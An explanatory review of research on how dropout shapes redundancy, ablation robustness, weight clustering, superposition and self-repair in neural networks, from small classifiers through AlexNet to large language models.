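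The true-label result fits less well. If copies kept those networks working, the one trained at p = 0.3 should have withstood more deletions than the one trained at p = 0.1. A likely explanation is that telling ten digits apart takes only a small part of the 4,096 hidden units, so most deletions remove nothing important at any dropout rate. Memorizing a separate arbitrary answer for every image leaves far fewer units to spare. If so, an ordinary network's robustness may come more from its spare capacity than from dropout.

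The experiment also lacks a network at p = 0, so it only compares dropout rates with each other. Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks without dropout for a different test, but those had 512 units per layer and trained for 640 passes, so they make a poor baseline. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much protection dropout provides, though it is good evidence of where that protection ends.

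Morcos and colleagues contrasted dropout with *batch normalization*, a training method that standardizes each unit's input across the current batch of examples. They trained 11-layer convolutional networks with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks with batch normalization were consistently more robust to cumulative ablation. Their channels were also less selective for single classes but carried more information about class overall. This suggests that each channel helped recognize several classes, which would mean that batch normalization changed the number of functions per unit. It is unclear whether this change also made the networks more robust, because the experiment changed both at once. The results also don't compare batch normalization directly with dropout, because the two methods were tested on different architectures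 and data.

If robust networks have less selective units, highly selective units may be dispensable. The ablations gave some support to this idea. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was −0.428, so deleting more selective channels tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which also picks out units that respond to several classes, gave similar results. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful.

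### Overall accuracy hides single classes

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* showed that deleting one channel can sharply lower a network's accuracy on particular classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of places. One channel in its fifth and last convolutional layer responded to beds. Deleting it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

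Each class makes up 1/365 of the test, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the overall score by about 0.06 points. Even if a network got every example of one class wrong, the overall score would fall by less than a third of a point.

As with the bed channel, deleting a channel selective for waterfalls badly hurt one class, lowering accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points. More than half of the channels in the fifth layer, when deleted, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Because the worst of 365 class results tends to look bad whatever is deleted, the researchers also deleted random directions, meaning fixed combinations of channels. These deletions did less damage to their worst-hit class than deleting single channels did. The researchers then removed channels one after another, each time choosing the one that hurt a given class most. Removing five lowered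 accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen channels had almost no effect.

The same paper also compares dropout conditions by the damage to individual classes, which is more informative than overall accuracy for someone who wants to remove a capability. The ordinary AlexNet already used dropout, but only in its fully connected layers, which come after the convolutional ones. The researchers trained a second version that also dropped half of the channels in the fifth convolutional layer at each training step. This version was 2% less accurate, but deleting any single channel in that layer did much less damage to the class it affected most.

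The equalization theorem would suggest this flattening, although the network is far outside the theorem's assumptions. But deleting channels one at a time can't show whether each class has true backups or depends on many channels that each contribute a small share. Deleting channels in succession could help distinguish the two, but the researchers did this on the ordinary AlexNet and not on the dropout version.

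Dropout also left far fewer channels that a person could interpret. The test compares the parts of an image where a channel is active with the parts that people have labeled as, for example, a bed or a wheel. A channel that matches no label may be a mixed unit, or it may serve a single function that the labels don't cover. The drop in interpretable channels therefore suggests, but does not establish, that each unit serves more functions.

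Dropout on the fifth layer increased the class-specific damage from deleting channels in the fourth layer, which had no dropout. The researchers call this compensation. Training plausibly puts class-specific information where dropout does not disrupt it, although they did not test that explanation. Someone planning a removal who examined only the fifth layer might conclude that the network had no specialized units left, when some of the specialization had moved to the fourth.

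### Random losses and targeted ones

Ablating units one at a time also misses units that back each other up. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, dealt with this by borrowing a method from game theory for dividing a reward among players who earned it together. Imagine that every unit starts switched off and that someone switches them on in random order. A unit's *Shapley value* is the average improvement in performance at the moment it comes on, over all possible orders:

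φ_i = average over orders of [V(units before i, and i) − V(units before i)],

where V is the performance of the network with only the listed units working.

In the earlier example, either unit A or unit B is enough to turn the output on. Whichever comes on first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, whereas single ablations gave both a score of zero. With k interchangeable copies, each gets 1/k. The exact calculation takes too many steps to carry out in a large network, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled orders at random and concentrated on finding the units with the highest values.

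They first applied the method to Inception-v3, a large image classifier. Replacing each of the ten highest-valued channels with its average output lowered the network's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and replacing 20 lowered it to 8%. Replacing 20 channels chosen at random from the network's 17,216 did not change its accuracy.

To test dropout, Ghorbani and Zou trained two copies of a smaller network, SqueezeNet, to classify photographs of celebrities by gender. The copy trained without dropout was 98.0% accurate, and the copy trained with each channel off half of the time was 95.0% accurate. The dropout network's Shapley values clustered more closely around zero, as one would expect if several channels shared each function. The dropout network also withstood the removal of high-value channels better, and it kept working after losing almost half of its channels, starting with the least valuable.

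The network had learned to work with a random half of its channels missing, but removing the top 30 of its 2,976 channels (1%) still destroyed its performance.

These results are compatible because dropout almost never removes a chosen set of units. At p = 0.5, the chance that 30 particular channels are all off in the same training step is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, so training puts little pressure on the network to survive that loss. Dropout protects against the average deletion, but someone who has ranked the units can look for the most damaging one. Even high dropout rates encourage only a modest number of backups, which are easy to remove deliberately.

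The top 30 channels supported everything the network did, so deleting them impaired the network as a whole and doesn't show that a single capability can be removed. On Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou looked for class-specific channels, excluding those most important to overall accuracy. Removing about 40 of them sharply reduced recognition of a class such as zebras and left the overall score intact. But Inception-v3 had no dropout in its convolutional layers, and they did not repeat the test on the SqueezeNet that had it.

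Large language models have similar weak points. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked each model's neurons by how much noise in the input changed their activity, then silenced the neurons in that order until the model broke down. Some models broke down after three neurons, while others took more than 20. The collapse was sudden. When asked for the capital of France, a 70-billion-parameter model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one neuron silenced, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three.

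Qin and colleagues did not compare models with and without dropout, so their result doesn't show what dropout would have changed. They also set the neurons to zero, and in a transformer the zeros themselves may cause part of the harm. Still, their result is a reason not to infer general robustness from the small effect of deleting one neuron.

### Attention heads and layers

In transformers, dropout can switch off whole attention heads instead of single units. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Scheduled DropHead*, did this at a rate of 0.2 while training English-to-German translation models on 4.5 million sentence pairs, because earlier evidence suggested that a few heads tend to dominate while others contribute little. One version kept the rate constant. In another, the rate started high, fell to zero early in training and then rose again, because the dominant heads emerge at the very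 beginning.

After training, they removed the dominant head and measured the change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The averages were:

| What the removed head attends to | No head dropout | Constant rate | Varying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source sentence, while encoding it | −0.47 | −0.31 | −0.28 |
| The source sentence, while translating | −1.05 | −0.79 | −0.70 |
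| The translation so far | −0.32 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

Head dropout reduced the damage in every case, by up to about 40%, but removing a dominant head still did some harm. The models with head dropout also translated better before any heads were removed, scoring 29.2 and 29.4 against 28.7, and kept more of their performance when the researchers pruned many heads. All of the models used ordinary dropout in their feed-forward layers, but the rate was 0.3 without head dropout and 0.2 with it, so the comparison isolates the effect of dropping heads fairly well but not perfectly.

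The largest experiments drop whole layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so skipping a layer passes the total on unchanged. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,400 training experiments with this method. The preferred recipe skips later layers more often than earlier ones and lowers every skip rate to zero by the end of training. In a model with 3.9 billion parameters, the last layer was skipped 80% of the time at the start.

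With every layer working, the model trained with layer dropout had a prediction error of 1.745, about the same as the 1.732 of a model trained without it. Skipping every other layer raised the error to 2.129 in the model trained with layer dropout and to 6.446 in the other. These errors correspond to the uncertainty of choosing among about 8 and 630 equally likely next words or word pieces, respectively.

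The dropout rates in this study had fallen to zero by the end of training, but the models still tolerated missing layers far better than models that had never had dropout. Later training without noise did not undo whatever arrangement the early noise had produced.

The pattern of dropout also determined which kinds of layer removal a model tolerated best. Elhoushi and colleagues trained some smaller models with dropout on every second layer only. These models coped best when scattered layers were skipped, but did no better than ordinary models when the final layers were cut off. Models with dropout in all layers, or with more of it in later ones, did better on that test. The random-label networks and SqueezeNet, which were much smaller, showed the same limit.

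But a layer contains many heads and thousands of neurons and takes part in nearly everything the model does, so surviving the loss of one doesn't imply that any particular function has a backup. Elhoushi and colleagues list as an open question whether dropping individual heads or neurons would make large language models comparably resilient.

### The decline of dropout in language models

The question is less urgent in one respect now that developers have largely stopped using ordinary dropout to pretrain language models. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces a steady fall in dropout rates from the 0.5 used in the first dropout paper. Elhoushi and colleagues give the rates for GPT-3, OPT and PaLM.

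| Model | Year | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer (for translation) | 2017 | 0.3 |
| BERT, GPT-2, T5 | 2018–2020 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, OPT | 2020, 2022 | Kept the original transformer's settings |
| PaLM | 2022 | Only in fine-tuning |
| LLaMA | 2023 | None reported |

The last entry is weaker than the others. A developer who reports no dropout has probably used none, but silence is not proof.

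Dropout has declined because it was meant to prevent overfitting, and a large model usually sees each text once, so it has little opportunity to overfit. Liu and colleagues tested whether dropout still helps under these conditions. They pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, on 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They also pretrained two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next word, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They used dropout rates from 0 to 0.3 and applied dropout to some models only for the first 35% of training.

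The models without dropout did better throughout. They predicted held-out text more accurately, and Pythia more often gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in pairs that differed in one point of grammar. After fine-tuning, BERT was better at answering questions about a passage and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Early dropout also reduced performance. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3.

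This applies when models train on each text once. *STLM Engineering Report* (Hillier, Guertler and colleagues, 2024) found that dropout still helped language models with fewer than 100 million parameters when they overfitted a small dataset. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reported clear gains from dropout for standard language models that go through the same data many times. Rates of 0.1 and 0.3 in the feed-forward layers helped, but 0.5 was too high. If good text becomes scarce and developers repeat it more, they could return to dropout for its original purpose of reducing overfitting.

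The conclusions of Liu and colleagues and Elhoushi and colleagues are also compatible, despite their papers' opposing titles. Liu and colleagues dropped individual activations, while Elhoushi and colleagues dropped whole layers, which saves computation as well.

### Are facts harder to edit after dropout?

Liu and colleagues also asked whether dropout changes how a model stores facts. They reasoned that dropout might lead a model to store several independent copies of a fact. If so, editing one copy would leave others that still produce the old answer, so models trained with dropout should be harder to edit.

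They tested this on BERT with facts in many different phrasings. Within each type of fact they shuffled the answers, so that a country might get the capital of another, and then tried to teach the model the new pairings. Success meant giving the new answer to phrasings held back from the editing. They used two methods:

- MEND changes the model's weights. A small auxiliary network takes the correction that ordinary fine-tuning would make and converts it into one that should leave other facts alone.
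- ReFT leaves the weights as they are and adjusts the model's internal activity in a few layers, within a small set of directions.

After enough training, MEND edits succeeded significantly more often in the models pretrained without dropout. With ReFT there was no significant difference. Liu and colleagues present the explanation by multiple copies as a hypothesis.

The evidence for the hypothesis is thin. The researchers did not delete any units or count any copies. They deliberately avoided methods that try to locate a fact inside a model, citing evidence that such methods depend heavily on the input and do not isolate stored knowledge cleanly. The models without dropout were also better overall, and a better model might be easier to edit for reasons unrelated to redundancy.

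The ReFT result does not show whether dropout changed how knowledge is stored. Liu and colleagues suggest that ReFT is less sensitive to how far apart the pieces of stored knowledge lie, which would explain why dropout made no difference. But we would also expect no difference if dropout had not changed the storage at all and MEND had responded to something else. A better test would be to take models with and without dropout that otherwise perform equally well, find the smallest set of neurons whose removal erases a fact in each, and compare the sizes of the sets.

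### The missing comparisons

If two networks differ only in dropout, any difference in how much ablation damages them is an effect of dropout. Redundancy may not explain that effect, because dropout also changes how well a network learns, which seems to affect robustness independently. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images were more robust to ablation than the five that did worst. So when models with head dropout translate better and also tolerate the loss of a head better, some of the added tolerance may come from whatever made them translate better.

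This objection is weaker against the other experiments. The AlexNet and SqueezeNet with channel dropout were more robust despite being less accurate, and accuracy did not change in the five-neuron layers. Together, these results are fairly convincing evidence that dropout itself reduces dependence on single units.

The evidence is much weaker for individual functions in large models. The experiments that measured effects on specific classes used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, while the experiments on large transformers removed entire layers and measured only overall prediction error. A language model could lose its ability to do arithmetic or recall a particular person with hardly any change in that error, just as AlexNet could lose its ability to recognize youth hostels with hardly any change in its overall accuracy.

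Much of what researchers know about backups in language models comes from GPT-2, which was trained with dropout. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found that other attention heads took over when the heads responsible for a task in GPT-2 small were removed, and suggested dropout as the cause. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) then observed compensation in language models trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, but may still increase it. Measuring any increase would require running the same ablations on two versions of GPT-2 that differ only in dropout.

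## Structural measurements: redundancy, features and clusters under dropout

Ablation measures the damage from losing a unit, but not how the network had arranged its information beforehand. Researchers have tried to measure that arrangement directly by calculating how much information units share, how many features a layer stores, or how easily a network divides into clusters. They found that dropout makes networks more redundant, as the theory predicts, but often makes them more modular too, which sounds like specialization. These results seem contradictory mostly because of what the scores count.

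### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Mutual information* is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A unit that always matches a fair coin flip carries one bit about it, and a unit unrelated to the coin carries none. *Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two units together carry about a target into parts. Either unit alone supplies the redundant part (R), only one of them supplies a unique part (U₁ or U₂), and the synergistic part (S) is available only from both together. For units X₁ and X₂ and a target Y,

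I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S,

where I stands for mutual information. These are three equations with four unknowns, so anyone who uses the decomposition has to choose a definition for one of the parts. A simple choice is to set R to the smaller of the two single-unit values. With one random bit as the target, this gives:

| Arrangement | X₁ alone | X₂ alone | Both | Type of information |
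|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units copy the target | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| Only X₁ copies the target | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Unique |
| The target is on when exactly one unit is on (XOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Synergistic |

Two units take part in the function in both the top and bottom rows. Deleting either unit destroys no information in the top row but all of it in the bottom row. The number of units that take part in a function is therefore a poor measure of its redundancy.

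Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, applied the decomposition to networks with two binary inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons each. Some networks learned COPY, where the correct output is always the first input. Others learned XOR, where the output is 1 when the inputs differ. The researchers trained each network with a dropout rate of 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. They then decomposed the information that each pair of neurons in a layer carried about the whole next layer, and averaged the results over the pairs.

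Dropout significantly increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. The result also held in networks with 20 neurons per layer and under a second definition of redundancy. Proca and colleagues also found signs that dropout led the COPY networks to discard the irrelevant input, which fits the theoretical result that dropout can eliminate weak functions while duplicating strong ones.

They then gave each neuron a synergy score, its average synergy with the other neurons in its layer, and set neurons to zero one by one in order of that score. With dropout, the networks tolerated the loss of more low-synergy neurons. The COPY networks kept working until more than half of their neurons had been removed, even when the most synergistic were removed first. The XOR networks remained fragile even after training at p = 0.5. Their performance fell quickly when the most synergistic neurons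 were removed first, and much more slowly in the opposite order.

One possible reason is that XOR is harder to protect with redundant copies. A chain of single neurons, one per layer, cannot compute it, so at least one layer needs two neurons working together. Suppose that a layer of ten neurons holds five copies of each of these two, and that any copy of one can work with any copy of the other. At p = 0.5, dropout turns off all copies of at least one of the two neurons in 6.2% of training steps. If a single neuron were enough and the layer held ten copies of it, the function would be lost in only 0.1% of steps. Proca and colleagues list other possible reasons, such as synergistic neurons carrying more information overall, but did not distinguish between them.

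The redundancy scores are shares of the total, so they can rise because other kinds of information have disappeared. Different information can also count as shared under the definition. Suppose two units each carry one random bit, the bits are unrelated, and the target consists of both. Neither unit can replace the other, but each carries one bit about the target, so the smaller value is 1 and the calculation gives one bit of redundancy. The second definition gives the same answer. Since the target in these experiments was a whole layer, some of the measured redundancy could be false in this way. It is unlikely that all of it was, because the networks with dropout survived more deletions.

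### Protection without full copies

Gutknecht and colleagues, who ran the five-neuron dropout experiment described earlier, avoid the choice of definition by calculating two averages that don't depend on it:

r = Σ_i I(X_i; Y) / I(all units; Y)

v = Σ_i I(X_i; Y | all other units) / I(all units; Y).

The *degree of redundancy*, r, is the number of units that can each supply a typical piece of information alone. The *degree of vulnerability*, v, is the number of units that are each essential to supplying a typical piece of information. The vertical bar means "given", so the terms in v count only what a unit adds to what the others supply.

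The two averages can change independently. Suppose a layer must carry two random bits, a and b.

| Units in the layer | r | v |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1 | 1 |
| a, a, b, b | 2 | 0 |
| a, b, and whether a and b differ | 1.5 | 0 |

The last arrangement is an error-correcting code like the three-unit one described earlier. It protects against the loss of any one unit as well as full copying does, but has a lower r.

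In the networks of Gutknecht and colleagues, dropout reduced v by a factor of roughly 100 in the layer where it acted. It raised r only moderately, in the first of the three layers they studied. One possible explanation is that the networks protected some of their information with codes instead of copies, as Srivastava and colleagues had expected. Another is that most of the information already had copies without dropout, so only the rest needed protection. The two averages can't distinguish these explanations.

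Vulnerability predicted ablation damage fairly well. In the networks trained without dropout, the rank correlation between a neuron's contribution to v and the accuracy lost by deleting it was 0.72. Common proxies, such as a neuron's weight size or activity statistics, mostly failed to predict the damage.

A vulnerability of zero doesn't guarantee that the network will still work after a unit is deleted. The other units still contain the information, but the weights that read those units are fixed and may not use it. The score also covers only the loss of one unit at a time. Wide layers can lose any single unit and keep almost all their information, so v is useless for comparing them. In an image autoencoder with up to 2,048 outputs per layer, for example, v was zero in every layer, apart from numerical error.

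### Clusters in the weights

Another approach ignores activity and looks only at the connections. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each neuron as a point and each connection as a link whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. They then divided the points into 12 groups and measured how much of the connection strength crossed between groups. Their score is the *n-cut*:

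n-cut = Σ_g (weight of the links leaving group g) / (total weight of the links attached to the neurons in group g).

A link inside a group counts twice in the denominator, once for each neuron it touches. If a group has internal links with a total weight of 3 and outgoing links with a total weight of 2, its contribution is 2/(3 + 3 + 2) = 0.25. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of connection weight that leaves a group, so a lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. Finding the best way to split the network into groups takes too long, so the researchers used a standard algorithm that finds a good split.

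Some clustering can arise because a few weights are large and most are small. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and calculated each shuffled network's n-cut. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions, its clusters come from how the weights are arranged.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports that dropout made networks more clusterable. One might expect the opposite, because dropout encourages each neuron to draw on many neurons in the previous layer instead of a few that might drop out. The researchers used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and pruned 90% of the weights after the main phase of training. With four groups instead of 12, dropout lowered the average n-cut from 2.000 to 1.840 on handwritten digits, from 1.880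 to 1.726 on pictures of clothing, and from 2.06 to 1.84 on small photographs.

The 2021 version tested more kinds of network, with 12 groups:

| Network and images | Pruned? | n-cut without dropout | n-cut with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | No | 10.02 | 9.97 |
| Fully connected, digits | Yes | 8.88 | 8.35 |
| Fully connected, clothing | Yes | 8.69 | 8.11 |
| Small convolutional, digits | No | 10.69 | 10.69 |
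| Small convolutional, digits | Yes | 10.46 | 10.27 |
| VGG, photographs | No | 8.19 | 8.84 |
| VGG, photographs | Yes | 8.13 | 6.34 |

The effect is real but less general than the headline result implies. In the VGG networks, which are larger convolutional image classifiers, dropout made unpruned networks less clusterable and pruned ones much more clusterable. In the small convolutional networks, dropout had little effect, and the pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. The strongest evidence therefore comes from networks that combined dropout with pruning, a sparsity constraint that can produce clusters by itself.

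The clusters were also far from separate. In the pruned digit networks, 70% of a group's connection weight still led outside the group, down from 74%. The 2020 paper calls even its clusterable networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Clusters seem to come from learning something. When the researchers trained networks on a set of random images with random labels that was too large to memorize, the networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Networks that memorized a smaller random set became clusterable. Most networks with dropout failed to memorize that set, and their clustering was weaker.

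It is less clear whether the clusters do different jobs. If different parts of a network handled different kinds of image, a network trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines should be more clusterable than one trained on either alone. But the n-cut for the mixture was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. Another test gave more support for a division of labor. Networks trained to add two digits shown side by side, which can be processed separately, were more clusterable relative to their shuffled versions than networks that saw the same digit twice. Neither test involved deleting a cluster to find out what it did.

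### Near-copies that look like modules

In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) proposed an explanation for the surprising effect of dropout. They grouped hidden units by how similarly the units behaved, not by their connections. Before the experiments, they too predicted that dropout would reduce modularity by spreading functions over many units.

The researchers trained 270 networks to classify handwritten digits and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Each had two hidden layers of 64 units. Some networks used dropout, at rates from 0.05 to 0.7, and others had penalties on the size of their weights. For every pair of units in a layer, the researchers calculated similarity in several ways. "Upstream" measures compare what drives the units, for example whether they are active on the same images. "Downstream" measures compare how the units affect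 the network's output or its error.

An algorithm then looked for the division into clusters with the highest modularity score:

Q = Σ_c (e_c − a_c²),

where e_c is the share of all similarity that lies between units inside cluster c, and a_c is e_c plus half of the share that lies between cluster c and the other clusters. The term a_c² is the share one would expect inside the cluster if similarity were unrelated to the clusters. With two equal clusters and no similarity between them, Q = (0.5 − 0.25) + (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. If all units are equally similar to each other, Q is about 0.

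Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, especially on the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. Units within a cluster became much more similar to each other than to units outside it, but the number of clusters hardly changed. A finer division of labor would have split the layer into more clusters. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout had turned the units of each cluster into near-copies of each other, and that the higher score has "little to do with the common-sense definition" of a module.

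This agrees with the condensation that Zhang and Xu observed, in which the weights of many units come to point in a few shared directions. It may also explain the weight clusters. Near-copies tend to have the same inputs and send output to the same neurons, so groups of copies in neighboring layers can form strongly connected blocks. Lange and colleagues suggest this explanation, but nobody has tested it on the networks of Filan and colleagues.

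A high clustering score can therefore accompany very different responses to deletion. Imagine a cluster of five similar units in a classifier of places:

- If the units are interchangeable copies that recognize beds, deleting four of them changes little and deleting all five removes the function.
- If each unit supplies a necessary part of the evidence for a bed, deleting any one of them does harm.
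- If every unit responds to both beds and waterfalls, deleting the cluster removes both functions.
- If another cluster also recognizes beds, even deleting all five units leaves the function in place.

The score can be the same in all four cases. It measures how similar or connected the units are, but removing a function depends on which units carry it and what else those units do. To show that a cluster is a removable module, a researcher has to delete the whole cluster, test the target function and all the others, and compare the damage with that from deleting other groups of the same size.

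The clusters also depend on how similarity is measured. Lange and colleagues often found different clusters when they used upstream similarity (what drives the units) than when they used downstream similarity (how the units affect the output), even in the same layer of the same network. Units that respond to the same images can affect the output differently. Downstream similarity is more relevant to deleting a function, but dropout raised modularity most clearly on the upstream measures. The researchers did not delete any units, so their evidence for redundancy is indirect. It is more convincing alongside the ablation experiments, in which networks with dropout tolerated the loss of individual units.

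### Fewer features in more mixed units

If several units carry the same feature, a layer has less room for other features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, looked for this effect by counting features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of features from a long list, with only a few active at a time. A feature need not correspond to a single unit.

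A plain count would treat a feature that is almost never active like one that is active all the time. The researchers therefore calculated each feature's share p_i of the total feature activity and defined the number of *effective features* as

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer stores more effective features than it has units.

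Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on three parity tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of 1s among four particular bits was odd or even. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to half. The drop was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones.

This seems to conflict with the coding-theory argument that dropout leads units to carry several features each. But the number of features in a layer and the number of features per unit are different quantities. Suppose a layer has N units and stores f features, and each feature occupies m units on average. Counting every combination of a feature and a unit that carries it gives f × m combinations, so

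average features per unit = f × m / N.

If a layer has 12 units and represents 12 features in one unit each, the average number of features per unit is 1. If dropout halves the number of features to 6 but spreads each over 4 units, the average rises to 6 × 4/12 = 2, so the units are more mixed. If each of the 6 features occupied only 2 units, the average would still be 1, and the layer could consist of unmixed pairs of copies. A drop in the number of features can therefore occur with more mixing, but doesn't imply it.

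The formula also shows why a sparse autoencoder need not find more features when a network adds copies. Copies are active together and so vary along one shared direction, which the autoencoder can record as a single feature. Bereska and colleagues propose that redundant copies used up the available capacity, so the networks dropped the less essential features. Wide networks have more spare capacity, which would explain why they lost fewer features.

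The proposal is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Accuracy fell along with the number of features, so the networks may have stored fewer features because dropout kept them from learning the tasks well. The researchers also didn't measure how many units carried each feature, which is m in the formula. F can fall even if no feature disappears, because activity can become concentrated in a few features. The absolute numbers depend on the autoencoder's settings, although comparisons made with the same settings are more trustworthy. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary.

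Mixed units can also form when a network has enough neurons for every feature to have its own. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarizes work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that random starting weights, regularization and noise can assign several features to one neuron early in training, after which training reinforces the overlap. A mixed unit is therefore not proof of superposition, and reducing superposition need not produce specialized units.

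### Dropout in the toy model of superposition

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues stores up to five features in two hidden units, so their arrangement can be seen directly instead of estimated. In informal experiments, adding dropout to the hidden units usually reduced superposition. At p = 0.4, the model stored at most four features, in opposite pairs, even when features were rare enough for the model without dropout to store all five. Dropout also worsened performance, but a model trained without dropout and stopped at the same level of performance still had much more superposition. Poorer learning alone therefore doesn't explain the loss of features in this model.

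In one case, however, dropout slightly increased superposition. When features were present most of the time and differed in importance, it caused this increase by leading the model to store some of the less important ones weakly.

The effect on individual units is harder to predict. Without dropout, rotating the hidden layer leaves the toy model's output unchanged, so nothing makes features line up with single units. Dropout breaks this symmetry because it switches off units rather than arbitrary directions. The units then become special directions in the layer, which researchers call a *privileged basis*. A privileged basis can make features either more or less likely to line up with single units.

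In one set of toy model experiments, features lined up with units at p = 0.4. In another, where features were rare and equally important, low dropout rates steered features away from single units, and features lined up with units only at rates above about 0.5. The effect mostly disappeared when features were common.

A small calculation shows why the preference can change. The example network has two hidden units and two features, uses dropout with p = 0.5, and doubles the surviving outputs. If only feature A is present, at a strength of 1, the output should be 1 for A and 0 for B.

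- **One unit per feature.** The output for A is either 0 or 2, so its squared error is always 1. B stays at 0.
- **Features spread over both units.** A raises both units equally, while B raises one and lowers the other. The output for A is 0, 1 or 2, with an average squared error of 1/2. With both units on, A's effects on the output for B cancel. When one unit drops out they no longer do, and B wrongly appears at full strength a quarter of the time. (In another quarter of cases its value would be negative, which the ReLU sets to 0.) This adds 1/4, for a total of 3/4.

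Spreading is better here because it reduces the error in A from losing a unit by more than it adds in false signals from B. But if the model also stores two more features, each pointing opposite to A or B, the spread arrangement produces false signals for another feature as well. Its total error then rises to 1, the same as when the features line up with single units.

This calculation shows that the same dropout rate can favor mixed units in one layer and leave no preference in another, depending on how many features share the space. It doesn't predict the dropout rate at which the toy model switches, because it holds fixed the weights that training could adjust.

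## Ablation studies of trained language models: self-repair

Most ablation research on language models uses models that someone else has already trained. Since 2022, several groups have found that removing a component often changes the output by much less than the component contributed, because later parts of the model compensate. This self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Researchers have traced it to several mechanisms, only some of which involve something like a backup component.

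### Measuring self-repair

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads the stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, while the neurons in the feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. After the last layer, a normalization step divides the stream by a measure of its size, and a final matrix turns the result into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability.

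Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each component adds to the logit of the correct next token. This *direct effect* excludes the component's influence through later components, and the calculation treats the final normalization as fixed. Ablating the component and rerunning the model gives the *total effect*, which includes all the resulting changes later in the model. If the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, something later in the model has compensated for the ablation. Without compensation, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since the ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later components that relied on it.

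Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of compensation as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. They use resample ablation, so the replacement output comes from unrelated text and its direct effect is usually close to zero. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, so that ablating it gives a ΔDE of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same head could also give other results:

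| Δlogit | Self-repair | What happened after the ablated head |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components did worse without the head |
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing compensated |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Compensation was partial |
| 0 | 0.5 | Compensation was complete |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Compensation was excessive, and the prediction improved |

The measure works only for components that write directly to the output. A head that mainly prepares information for later heads may have almost no direct effect, so the measure is little help in determining whether anything compensated for its loss. A positive value also doesn't show that another component took over the ablated head's function.

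### Name movers and their backups

The first well-studied case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is the name that appears only once, Mary. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of the examples. The average difference across all examples was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

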